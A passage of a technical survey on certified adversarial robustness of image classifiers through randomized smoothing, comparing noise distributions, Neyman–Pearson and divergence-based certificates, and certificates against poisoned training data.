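| 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.83λ | 1.35λ | 1.86λ |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 2.25λ | 2.60λ | 3.11λ |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51λ | 0.80λ | 0.80λ |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11λ | 0.55λ | 0.55λ |

*TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying classifiers against image transformations, gives the difference radius for one-dimensional Laplace noise when p_A > ½ > p_B. For p_A = ½, it prints −λ ln(4 p_B (1 − p_A)), which lacks the factor of ½. With p_B = 0.1, the printed formula gives a radius of 1.61λ, but the one-pixel classifier changes its label at 0.80λ.

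In practice these refinements often make no difference, because implementations usually set p_B to 1 − p_A (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*). This gives the two-label radius, and no certificate for a picture whose p_A is ½ or less.

The tightness proof also assumes that the attacker can change one pixel by any amount. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the attack on the one-pixel classifier has to raise a single value by 1.61, which is impossible in an image whose values lie between 0 and 1. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) obtains significantly larger ℓ1 certificates from the same classifiers and noise by requiring the attacked image to stay within this range.

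### Uniform noise

Uniform noise does better than Laplace noise for ℓ1 certification, although Laplace noise seems the natural match for the norm because its density depends only on the ℓ1 length of the noise. The formula for Laplace noise is tight, but that doesn't rule out a better certificate from another noise distribution.

Uniform noise adds an independent draw from the interval between −λ and λ to each coordinate, so the noisy copies of a picture are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attack of ℓ1 size r shifts the cube, leaving at most r/(2λ) of the original cube's volume uncovered. The density inside the overlap stays the same, so no label's probability can change by more than r/(2λ). Label A therefore stays ahead of label B if r is below λ(p_A − p_B), or below λ(2p_A − 1) if only p_A is known.

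Laplace noise limits the factor by which an attack can change a probability, whereas uniform noise limits the amount an attack can add or subtract. As p_A approaches 1, the Laplace radius therefore grows without limit, but the uniform radius never exceeds λ.

Yang and colleagues prove a formula that covers both. If the noise is independent across coordinates, with a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, the tight ℓ1 radius is the value that one coordinate of the noise stays below with probability p_A. This makes it easy to compare the two kinds of noise at the same standard deviation σ:

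| p_A | Laplace radius | Uniform radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.90 | 1.14σ | 1.39σ |
| 0.99 | 2.77σ | 1.70σ |

Uniform noise gives the larger certified radius up to a p_A of about 0.94. This doesn't show which noise is better in practice, because a network may have a different p_A under each kind of noise, and a defender can choose a different σ for each. To find out, one has to train networks and certify them.

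Yang and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using noise training for both kinds of noise. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ1 radius. It also includes splitting noise, a later method from Levine and Feizi's *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (2021). Levine and Feizi matched the earlier setup as closely as they could and reported the best of 15 noise levels at each radius.

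| Data and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, splitting | 72% | 63% | 51% | 43% | 34% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |

Uniform noise beats Laplace noise at every radius, and by a wide margin at the larger ones. Yang and colleagues explain this theoretically by showing that, for a suitable definition of "optimal", the best noise has surfaces of equal density that form a Wulff crystal. This is the shape of a crystal with minimal surface energy. For ℓ1 attacks it is a cube, whereas the surfaces for Laplace noise are high-dimensional diamonds.

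Zhang and colleagues, working at about the same time, focus on a different weakness, which is that in high dimensions almost all Laplace noise has nearly the same ℓ1 length. For a CIFAR-10 image that length is about 3,072λ, with a standard deviation of only 55λ, so practically no noisy copy is close to the original. They multiply the Laplace density by a negative power of the ℓ1 length, which concentrates the noise nearer the centre, and report better certificates than earlier methods.

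### Splitting noise and exact certificates

Levine and Feizi keep the radius formula for uniform noise but replace the added noise with random splitting. For each pixel, they draw a random split point s between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least ½ (they treat smaller values of λ in a similar way). If s is below 1, it splits the range of pixel values into two parts, and the pixel becomes the midpoint of the part that contains it. If s is 1 or more, there is no split and the pixel becomes ½.

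For example, an attacker might change a pixel from 0.3 to 0.4. If the split is at 0.5, both values become 0.25 and the attack has no effect. If the split is at 0.35, the original value becomes 0.175 and the altered one becomes 0.675. The results differ only if the split falls between the two values, which happens with probability 0.1/(2λ). The probability that the two processed pictures differ is at most the sum of these probabilities over all pixels, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), which is the same bound as for uniform noise.

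Adding up probabilities in this way doesn't require the splits to be independent. Levine and Feizi therefore fix an offset for each pixel in advance and draw a single random number, which determines every split. Since ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255, only 2λ · 255 different outcomes matter, and running the network on all of them gives p_A and p_B exactly. At the largest noise level they tested, this takes about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000, and 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 13.44.

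The same trick fails for additive uniform noise. If a classifier returns A when the first of two pixels exceeds the second by more than 0.4, adding the same random number to both pixels doesn't affect its output. Changing the pixels from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) therefore lowers the probability of A from 1 to 0. With independent uniform noise and λ = ½, the same change could lower it by at most 0.4.

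An exact certificate has no failure probability, and it can certify images whose p_A is below ½. This accounts for most of the advantage over uniform noise at moderate noise levels. When Levine and Feizi drew independent splits and estimated p_A by sampling, accuracy was close to that under uniform noise.

At high noise levels, most of the gain comes from the base classifier being more accurate. With λ around 6, about 92% of the pixels contain no information about the original under either kind of noise. Those pixels are all exactly ½ under splitting noise, whereas under uniform noise they can take any value in a wide range, and the network has to learn to ignore that variation.

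### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

In April 2026 Lin and colleagues published ℓ1 figures far above all of these. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), is named after an approximation in statistics and can be used with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise. The table compares its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with those they report for certificates that estimate p_A by running the network on noisy copies of the input.

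| Noise and method | Noise training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, sampling | no | 12.8% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Laplace, sampling | yes | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Laplace, LBS | no | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Uniform, sampling | yes | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Uniform, LBS | no | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

On ImageNet, LBS with uniform noise scores 71.6% at radius 0.5 and 49.9% at radius 3, compared with 53.6% and 30.8% for sampling with noise training.

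The radius formula for Laplace noise is tight for a given p_A, so LBS must use other information about the network to get these results. It runs the network once on the original picture, computes how the features before the last layer respond to small changes in the input, and assumes that they respond to the noise in the same linear way.

Together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the network's output scores. LBS replaces that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It draws 100,000 lists and counts how often label A has the highest probability. The Clopper–Pearson bound for that count then replaces p_A in the usual radius formula.

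The result, which Lin and colleagues call a statistically valid lower bound, is valid for draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The certificate requires a lower bound on how often the actual network returns A on noisy pictures, and nothing in the method guarantees that this frequency is close to the one for the Dirichlet draws.

The paper bounds the error of the Dirichlet step when the output scores have little variance, but it doesn't bound the error of the linear approximation or subtract either error from p_A. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of about 28. The paper also states that its theory covers Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, and it obtains the ℓ1 figures by putting its estimate into the formulas of Yang and colleagues.

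Their own baselines suggest that the approximation fails badly. In their ℓ2 experiments with σ = 0.5, they sampled 100,000 noisy copies of each picture for a network trained without noise. The smoothed classifier gave the correct label, with enough confidence for a certificate, on 8.4% of pictures. The reported figure for LBS, also without noise training, is 85.4%. With that many samples, the error in an estimate of p_A is a fraction of a percentage point, so a conservative confidence bound can't explain the gap. Most likely the Dirichlet frequencies reflect how the network behaves very close to the clean picture, where it is accurate, and are a poor guide to its behavior on the noisy pictures used in the smoothed classifier's vote.

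If LBS is treated as a classifier of its own, which returns the label with the highest Dirichlet parameter, the proof no longer applies. Smoothing certificates compare the same base classifier under two noise distributions, but LBS builds a new linear approximation for each image. An attacker can change that approximation by changing the image, and no theorem in the paper limits by how much.

The LBS figures are estimates that depend on the network being nearly linear across the range of the noise, so they don't belong in the same ranking as the certified accuracies for Laplace, uniform and splitting noise. The method is fast, taking 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 9.8 for sampling. To turn its output into a certificate, one would have to prove how far the network can deviate from the linear approximation under the noise, and lower p_A accordingly.

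## The tight Gaussian certificate, and where divergence bounds are still used

Cohen and colleagues replaced the Rényi argument for Gaussian noise with one from statistical hypothesis testing. Their certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

and no larger radius is valid for every classifier with these two probabilities. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1.28) = 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The picture that gets "cat" on 90% of noisy copies and "dog" on 6% now has a radius of 1.42σ, up from 1.20σ with the Rényi formula. With only two labels, the tight radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

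### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length r to a picture x. Let X be a noisy copy of x, and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. The base classifier returns A on some region of the space of images. We know only that X lands in this region with probability p_A, so a certificate must hold even if, of all the regions where X lands with that probability, this is the one where Y lands least often.

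The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies that region. It contains the points with the lowest likelihood ratio, which is the density of Y divided by the density of X, up to the threshold t at which the region's probability under X reaches p_A. Any other region with the same probability under X replaces some of these points with a set that is equally likely under X. The points removed have ratios of at most t and their replacements have ratios of at least t, so the swap cannot lower the probability under Y.

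For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Points with equal ratios form a flat surface perpendicular to δ, and the points with ratios below t fill everything on one side of such a surface. That is a half-space. So the worst classifier returns A up to a flat boundary and never beyond it. Only this one direction matters, so the number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula.

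Along the attack direction, measured in units of σ, the noise is a standard normal variable. The boundary of the half-space therefore lies at Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the attack moves the centre of the noise towards it by r/σ. On the attacker's picture, A keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

With p_A = 0.9 and an attack of length σ, this is Φ(0.28), or 61%. For the runner-up B, the worst region is the half-space at the far end, where the likelihood ratios are highest, and B's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Since Φ is increasing, A stays ahead if

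Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

which rearranges to r < R.

A single classifier can combine both worst cases. If p_A + p_B is at most 1, the two half-spaces don't overlap, so a classifier can return A on one, B on the other, and further labels in the strip between them. Its probabilities for A and B are exactly p_A and p_B, and an attack longer than R in the direction of δ puts B ahead of A. The same construction works in every direction, so a certificate based only on p_A and p_B can cover the ball of radius R but no attack outside it.

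Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear base classifier with two labels leaves its labels unchanged for any σ, and that R equals the true distance to its boundary. With a curved boundary, the true radius of g can be larger than R.

A later result gives a shorter proof. For any label, Φ⁻¹ of its probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The values for A and B start Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) apart, so this gap shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance.

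The radius guarantees only that A stays in the lead, and that lead can become very small near the edge. With two labels and p_A = 0.9, an attack of length 1.2σ can leave A with 53%. The smoothed classifier's label is still A, but 100 noisy copies usually aren't enough to tell that A is ahead. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this to make their prediction procedure return no label on many pictures, without changing g's label.

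### How much the Rényi radius gives away

The table compares the two radii for two labels, using the best order α for the Rényi formula of Li and colleagues.

| p_A | Rényi radius | Tight radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42σ | 0.52σ | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.03σ | 1.28σ | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 1.91σ | 2.33σ | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 2.58σ | 3.09σ | 0.83 |

Certifying a radius of σ takes a p_A of about 0.84 with the tight formula and about 0.89 with the Rényi formula.

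The ratio near p_A = 1/2 has a simple closed form. Write p_A = 1/2 + η with η small. The slope of Φ at zero is 1/√(2π), so the tight radius is approximately √(2π) · ησ, or 2.51ησ. For the Rényi radius, expanding the generalised mean M to second order gives

2M ≈ 1 − 2αη².

The threshold −ln(2M) is then about 2αη². Setting it equal to the noise divergence αr²/(2σ²) gives r = 2ησ. The order α cancels, so every order gives about the same radius near a tie. The ratio of the two radii is 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

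As p_A approaches 1, the ratio tends to 1, but so slowly that it is only 0.86 at p_A = 0.999999. With 100,000 noisy copies and the usual 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p_A cannot exceed 0.99993, where the ratio is about 0.85. So in practice the Rényi formula gives a radius 15 to 20 per cent smaller than the two-label radius.

### What a single divergence number leaves out

The loss comes from the data-processing step, where the Rényi argument allows for the possibility that turning noisy images into labels doesn't reduce the divergence. At a finite order above 1, the divergence stays the same only if the likelihood ratio is constant over each label's region. Under Gaussian noise the ratio varies continuously and without limit, so every classifier with two labels reduces the divergence.

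When p_A = 0.9, the Rényi formula can certify attacks up to length 1.03σ. At that length and the best order, 1.47, the divergence between the two noise distributions is 0.78, just enough to allow a tie between two labels. But even the worst half-space classifier gives A a probability of 60%, and the divergence between its label distributions with and without the attack is only 0.50.

Combining Rényi bounds of several orders doesn't recover the loss. With two labels, the only tied distribution gives each label probability one half. Several bounds together rule out that distribution only if one of them does so alone, and the best single order certifies a radius of 1.03σ.

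This problem does not arise for Laplace noise with two labels, because the likelihood ratio has a maximum. The Rényi divergence at infinite order is the logarithm of that maximum, which is r/λ for an ℓ1 attack of size r. The one-pixel classifier that attains the ℓ1 radius returns B only where the ratio equals its maximum, so B's probability grows by the full factor e^(r/λ). The ratio varies over A's region, but with two labels A loses exactly the probability that B gains. With three or more labels, A's loss need not equal B's gain, so the divergence at infinite order is no longer enough. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio has no maximum, so this divergence is infinite and gives no certificate.

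### Does the tight argument need isotropic noise?

Li and colleagues responded to the tight result by arguing that its analysis depends on isotropic noise, which is the same in every direction, and so doesn't extend to other norms. This describes the Gaussian calculation, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma behind it holds for any two densities. The worst region is a half-space because the noise is Gaussian, and isotropy only makes the radius the same in every attack direction. Laplace noise is not isotropic, yet Teng, Lee and Yuan derived its tight ℓ1 radius from the same lemma, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that this radius is tight for two labels.

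Yang and colleagues derived certificates for many kinds of noise against attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. One of their two methods calculates the probability of the Neyman–Pearson region directly from the surfaces on which the noise has equal density. It works when those surfaces are highly symmetric, such as concentric spheres or cubes.

Their other method follows the probability as the noise moves. Let G(p) be the fastest rate at which any region with probability p can gain probability as the centre of the noise starts to move. Its reciprocal is the least distance the attacker must travel per unit of probability gained. The wrong labels start with a total of 1 − p_A and need to reach one half, so the certified radius is

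R = ∫ dp / G(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

This integral reproduces the three main two-label formulas. In the first row, n is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Noise | Norm | G(p) up to p = 1/2 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ2 | n(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
| Laplace | ℓ1 | p/λ | λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))) |
| Uniform | ℓ1 | 1/(2λ) | λ(2p_A − 1) |

The integral is always a valid certificate, and it is tight for these three. It is not tight in every case, because the region that grows fastest at one moment may not grow fastest later.

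Norms other than ℓ2 pose a problem for both Neyman–Pearson and Rényi certificates. An ℓ∞ attack can change every coordinate at once, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. This is 0.018 on CIFAR-10, or between four and five steps on the 0–255 scale, and 0.0026 on ImageNet, or less than one step. Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of noise improves on this dependence on d if the certificate uses only the label probabilities, as Rényi certificates do.

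### Certification with f-divergences

Rényi bounds are one case of a more general method. The method in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) works with any smoothing noise and any f-divergence. An f-divergence of Q from P is the average under P of φ(q/p), where q/p is the likelihood ratio and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the same event. Choosing φ(u) = (u^α − 1)/(α − 1) gives a quantity that determines the Rényi divergence of order α.

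The exact problem is to find the smallest lead of A over B among all the noise distributions that an attacker can produce, one for each permitted δ. Because that set has an awkward shape, Dvijotham and colleagues replace it with a divergence ball, which contains every distribution whose divergence from the original noise is at most τ, a bound on the divergence that any permitted attack can cause. The ball contains every distribution the attacker can produce, so a certificate that holds over the whole ball is valid. It may be conservative, because the ball also contains many distributions that no attacker can produce.

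Searching the ball is easy because only p_A and p_B matter. Let a, b and c be the new probabilities of A, of B, and of all other labels together. The task is to minimise a − b subject to

- a + b + c = 1, with none of them negative
- D((a, b, c) ‖ (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B)) ≤ τ.

This is a convex problem with three unknowns, which a computer solves almost instantly. If the minimum is positive, the label is certified. Reducing the images to three numbers does not loosen the bound, because the ball includes distributions that rescale the noise density by a constant within each label's region. For these distributions, the divergence is the same whether it is computed over images or labels.

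With a limit on a single Rényi divergence, the problem gives the same threshold as Li and colleagues. Limiting several divergences at once shrinks the set.

The hockey-stick divergences make the certificate tight. They take their name from the graph of max(u − β, 0), which is flat up to β and then rises. For β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence of order β is

H_β(Q‖P) = the maximum over all events S of Q(S) − β·P(S).

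PixelDP's privacy condition has the same form. With β = e^ε, H_β is the smallest δ for which Q(S) ≤ e^ε·P(S) + δ holds for every event S.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, list formulas for several kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise and an attack of length r, measured in units of σ, and β of at least 1,

H_β = Φ(r/2 − ln β/r) − β·Φ(−r/2 − ln β/r).

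When p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and r = 1.28, the tight radius, the formula gives H_β = 0.273 at β = 2.27. B's probability on the attacker's picture is then at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.50, which is exactly a tie. A single hockey-stick divergence therefore reproduces the tight radius, which no single Rényi divergence could do.

The value 2.27 is the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst half-space. It changes with p_A, so a defender needs H_β at many values of β and uses the ones that suit the image being classified. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that two values are enough for any image, one for A and one for B.

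The same formula explains much of PixelDP's weakness. The privacy approach was sound, but its standard bound on δ for Gaussian noise was very loose. PixelDP's best certificate for these probabilities had ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.069 at a distance of 0.39σ, while the exact δ for the same ε and distance is about 0.002.

The big advantage of Rényi divergences is that they add up over independent coordinates. The hockey-stick divergence has no such rule, and Rose and Oprea have to compute it by numerical integration for Laplace noise on a whole image. They recommend hockey-stick divergences where available and Rényi divergences of all orders otherwise.

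Yang and colleagues accept that the framework can match the Neyman–Pearson certificate in principle, but they judge its radii too loose in practice for non-Gaussian noise. They base this on comparing Laplace results for classifiers trained in the same way. A version of the framework that uses more information about the base classifier than p_A and p_B can certify larger radii, but Yang and colleagues say it is 100 times slower.

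### Comparing kinds of noise by their Rényi divergence

Zheng and colleagues (2020) instead used a Rényi measure to compare kinds of noise. They counted noise as robust if no attack could push the divergence above a set limit, and asked how large such noise must be. They found that noise robust to ℓ∞ attacks must have a large ℓ2 norm on average.

Yang and colleagues object that this notion of robustness is not the standard one and that the result implies nothing about certified radii. The objection holds because a small Rényi divergence is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary. With uniform noise, for example, any attack moves part of the cube of noisy copies outside the original cube, where the original density is zero, so the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1. Uniform noise therefore offers no protection by this measure, but it gives much better ℓ1 certificates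 than Laplace noise.

Rényi divergences of order below 1 stay finite, but they still give a loose certificate under uniform noise. At p_A = 0.9 with two labels, the best of them certifies an ℓ1 radius of about 0.21λ, while total variation distance gives the tight radius of 0.80λ. Which divergence gives the tight radius therefore depends on the noise, and a ranking of noises by one Rényi measure partly reflects how well that measure suits each of them.

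### Certificates against poisoned training data

For a single image with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, the formulas above leave little reason to use divergence bounds. They remain useful when the randomness has several stages, because one can bound each stage separately and combine the results.

Rose and Oprea certify classifiers against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples. They treat training and prediction together as the base classifier, so its input is the whole training set plus the test picture. The smoothing procedure draws k training examples at random with replacement (bagging), adds Laplace, Gaussian or uniform noise to each, and trains a network on the result. It can also replace some labels at random, or add noise to the test picture to defend against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger during training and uses it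 at test time. After repeating this thousands of times, it returns the majority label.

A direct Neyman–Pearson calculation is impractical here. With n training examples there are n^k possible draws, and the density of the noisy training set is an average over all of them, so the likelihood ratio at a point depends on every draw that could have produced it.

The way around this is that f-divergences are jointly convex. If two distributions are averages with the same weights, the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the divergences between matching parts. Rose and Oprea match each draw from the clean training set with the same draw from the poisoned one. If m examples are poisoned, the number s of poisoned examples in a draw follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability m/n. If each poisoned example moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the draw as a whole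 moves by at most ε√s. The bound is therefore

τ = Σ P(s) · D(ε√s/σ), summed over s from 0 to k,

where D(r) is the divergence between two Gaussians r standard deviations apart. The n^k parts have become k + 1 terms. Using another noise or another divergence only requires a different D.

MNIST has 60,000 training pictures. If 300 of them (0.5%) are poisoned and each network trains on 100 draws, about 39% of networks see at least one poisoned picture. Without noise, we have to assume that an attacker controls all of these networks, so A needs a lead of 79 percentage points over B. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 reduces the required lead. The total variation distance between two Gaussians is 2Φ(r/2) − 1, so for ε = 1 the bound τ is 0.285 and the required lead is 57 points. For ε = 2 it is 76 points, almost as large as without noise.

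The experiments follow the same pattern. On MNIST, with these values of k and σ, Rose and Oprea certified substantially more poisoning for ε = 1 than bagging alone could, but the two certificates nearly coincided by ε = 2. Bagging alone was always more accurate on unpoisoned data because noise makes the training images harder to learn from.

Rényi divergences would do badly in this example. With two labels, the corresponding Rényi bound at orders above 1 requires a lead of at least 93 points, which is worse than using no noise and counting every affected network as lost. Most draws contain no poisoned picture, but a few contain several, and the Rényi divergence heavily weights the very large likelihood ratios in those few. Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences for their reported certificates.

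Each MNIST configuration used 10,000 trained networks, and each CIFAR-10 configuration used 1,000. Gaussian noise was the best choice in most settings. Uniform noise was competitive only against ℓ1 changes when less than about 1.2% of the data was poisoned. Laplace noise beat Gaussian noise only against ℓ1 changes at poisoning rates of 1.5% or more, and then only slightly. Random label changes improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks.

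The largest gains over RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the entire training set without bagging, came against backdoor attacks. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, RAB's certified accuracy was essentially zero beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method's was still over 45% at 2% poisoning.

RAB needs a lot of noise because every poisoned example stays in the training set and adds to the total change. In the example with 300 poisoned pictures, that change can have a length of up to 17.3ε. For ε = 1 and p_A = 0.99, certifying it requires σ of at least 7.4, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

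The 45% result shows that the new bound is much stronger than RAB's, but a useful defence for a two-class task would have to certify well over half of the pictures. A classifier that always answers "1" is right on about half of the pictures in this task, and no amount of poisoning can change its answer.

Composition can also loosen the bound. The bound compares matching draws one at a time, as if each training set came with a record of which examples were drawn. Rose and Oprea show that the slack is exactly the divergence this extra information adds. With bagging alone and no duplicate examples, the training set already identifies the draw, so there is no slack and they recover an earlier tight certificate for bagging. With noise, different draws can produce the same training set, so the bound can be loose.

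The bound can be loose for a particular attack. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 1, each network is trained on one of them plus Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the attacker changes the 0 to 1 and the 1 to 0. This leaves the distribution of the networks' training data unchanged, so the true divergence is zero. But the bound compares each number with its altered version, so it gives a total variation distance of 0.38.

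BagFlip, an earlier certificate for bagging with randomly altered pixel values and labels, is loose in the same way. Rose and Oprea reproduce its radii exactly and point out that it also assumes the network has access to the identities of the examples it received. Networks trained in the ordinary way don't have this information, so they can withstand more poisoning than either certificate guarantees.

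## A Rényi bound on the accuracy lost under attack

Certificates based on a majority vote need many runs of the network for every picture. A faster defence adds noise once, runs the network once and returns the resulting label. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues used Rényi divergences to analyse this single-draw classifier in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), and extended the analysis in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021). Since the label is random, no theorem can guarantee that it stays the same, so theirs limit how far an attacker can raise the error rate.

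### One draw instead of a vote

On any image, the single-draw classifier is wrong exactly as often as the base classifier f is wrong on noisy copies of that image. Its average accuracy therefore equals f's average accuracy under noise.

Suppose f is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. The smoothed classifier g is then right on every picture, while the single-draw classifier is wrong 10% of the time. If f is instead right on only 40% of the copies of each picture and gives the same wrong label on the rest, g is always wrong, while the single-draw classifier is right 40% of the time.

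The attacker knows the network and the noise distribution and picks the change most likely to cause an error, but must pick it before the classifier draws its noise. The guarantee covers one query at a time. If the classifier mislabels an unaltered picture on 10% of noise draws, anyone who submits that picture ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

The 2021 paper mixes up the two classifiers at one point. Pinot and colleagues claim that an attack can succeed only on pictures where the top label has a small lead, which is true of the vote, but their formula is for the single-draw classifier. If an attack moves the label probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the vote doesn't change, but the single-draw error rate doubles.

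A defender can also fix a set of noise draws in advance and take a vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, this gives a deterministic classifier whose adversarial error is closely related to that of the single-draw classifier.

### Which kinds of noise qualify

Pinot and colleagues call a randomised classifier robust at attack size r and level ε if, for every input x and every change δ of norm at most r,

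D(labels at x ‖ labels at x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here D can be the Rényi divergence of a chosen order α or the total variation distance.

By the data-processing inequality, it is enough to bound the divergence between the two noise distributions. The 2019 theorem covers noise from the exponential family, whose densities are proportional to exp(θ·t(z) + k(z)) for fixed functions t and k and a parameter θ. The theorem requires that a bounded shift change t and k by a bounded amount everywhere. The likelihood ratio is then bounded, which bounds the divergence at every order.

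Laplace noise meets the condition, with t(z) equal to the ℓ1 norm of z and θ = −1/λ, and an ℓ1 attack of size r gives ε = r/λ. Gaussian noise belongs to the exponential family but fails the condition, because t includes z² and a shift by r changes z² by 2rz + r², which is unbounded in z. Pinot and colleagues prove the Gaussian case separately, with ε = αr²/(2σ²). The 2021 theorem has σ instead of σ², though its proof has the correct formula. For σ below 1, the misprint makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

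The experiments also use exponential noise, which is never negative. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because lowering a pixel can make the Rényi divergence infinite, as can also happen with uniform noise.

The noise can also be added to a hidden layer. The bound then depends on how much the layers before the noise can enlarge the attacker's change, not on the layers after it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.55 after the first layer, a CIFAR-10 network had 90.0% accuracy, about the same as with noise of standard deviation 0.2 to 0.3 on the image. The larger noise doesn't by itself make the network more robust, because the first layer may also enlarge the attacker's change.

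### From one picture to the average error

Let v be the density of the noisy copies of the original picture and w the density for the attacked one. Let E be the set of noisy images that f misclassifies, and q its probability under v. Hölder's inequality gives

∫_E w = ∫_E (w · v^(−(α−1)/α)) · v^((α−1)/α) ≤ (∫_E w^α v^(1−α))^(1/α) · q^((α−1)/α).

Extending the last integral from E to the whole space can only increase it, and it then equals e^((α−1)D), where D is the Rényi divergence of w from v. The error probability under attack is therefore at most

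(q · e^D)^((α−1)/α).

Mironov gives this proof in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) and credits the result to a 2014 cryptography paper. The bound is weaker for rarer events. In Mironov's example, with order 10 and a divergence of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586, a factor of 1.17. A probability of one in a million can rise by a factor of at most 4.36.

To get from one picture to the whole test distribution, average both sides. The function q^((α−1)/α) is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average q (Jensen's inequality). If R is the average error in noise and R_adv the average error under attack, then

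R_adv ≤ (e^ε · R)^((α−1)/α).

This is the multiplicative theorem of Pinot and colleagues, who write β for the order. They remark that any other bound on event probabilities would work in the same way. Such a bound has to be a concave function of q, as in their own proof, although they write "convex" in the remark.

So average accuracy under noise limits the damage from attacks, as long as the classifier adds noise in use too. Without the noise, the theorem gives no bound, and the one-dimensional classifier from the introduction, which is 99.2% accurate under noise, fails after a tiny shift.

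### An example with 1% error

With Gaussian noise, the best order has a simple formula. Write t = √(2 ln(1/q)). The bound is smallest at α = tσ/r, provided this is above 1, and its value there is

exp(−(t − r/σ)²/2).

For a 1% error rate and an attack of ℓ2 size σ, t is 3.03, so the best order is about 3 and the bound is 12.6%. Order 2 gives 16.5%, and order 10 gives a useless bound above 100%.

The exact worst case is a half-space classifier, whose error rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ) = Φ(−2.33 + 1), or 9.2%. This function is also concave in q, so it bounds the average error in the same way.

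Total variation distance gives a third bound. An attack can add at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 to the error, which is 38.3 percentage points at r = σ.

| Error in noise | Rényi bound at r = σ | Total variation bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 38.4% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 39.3% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 51.9% | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| 20% | 73.0% | 58.3% | 56.3% |

The Rényi bound is much better than the total variation bound when errors are rare, but worse at error rates of 10% and above. The exact formula is better than both and just as easy to compute.

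With Laplace noise, we can avoid this compromise by letting α go to infinity. The bound then becomes q · e^(r/λ), the same tight limit as in the ℓ1 section, so an ℓ1 attack of size λ can raise a 1% error rate to at most about 2.7%.

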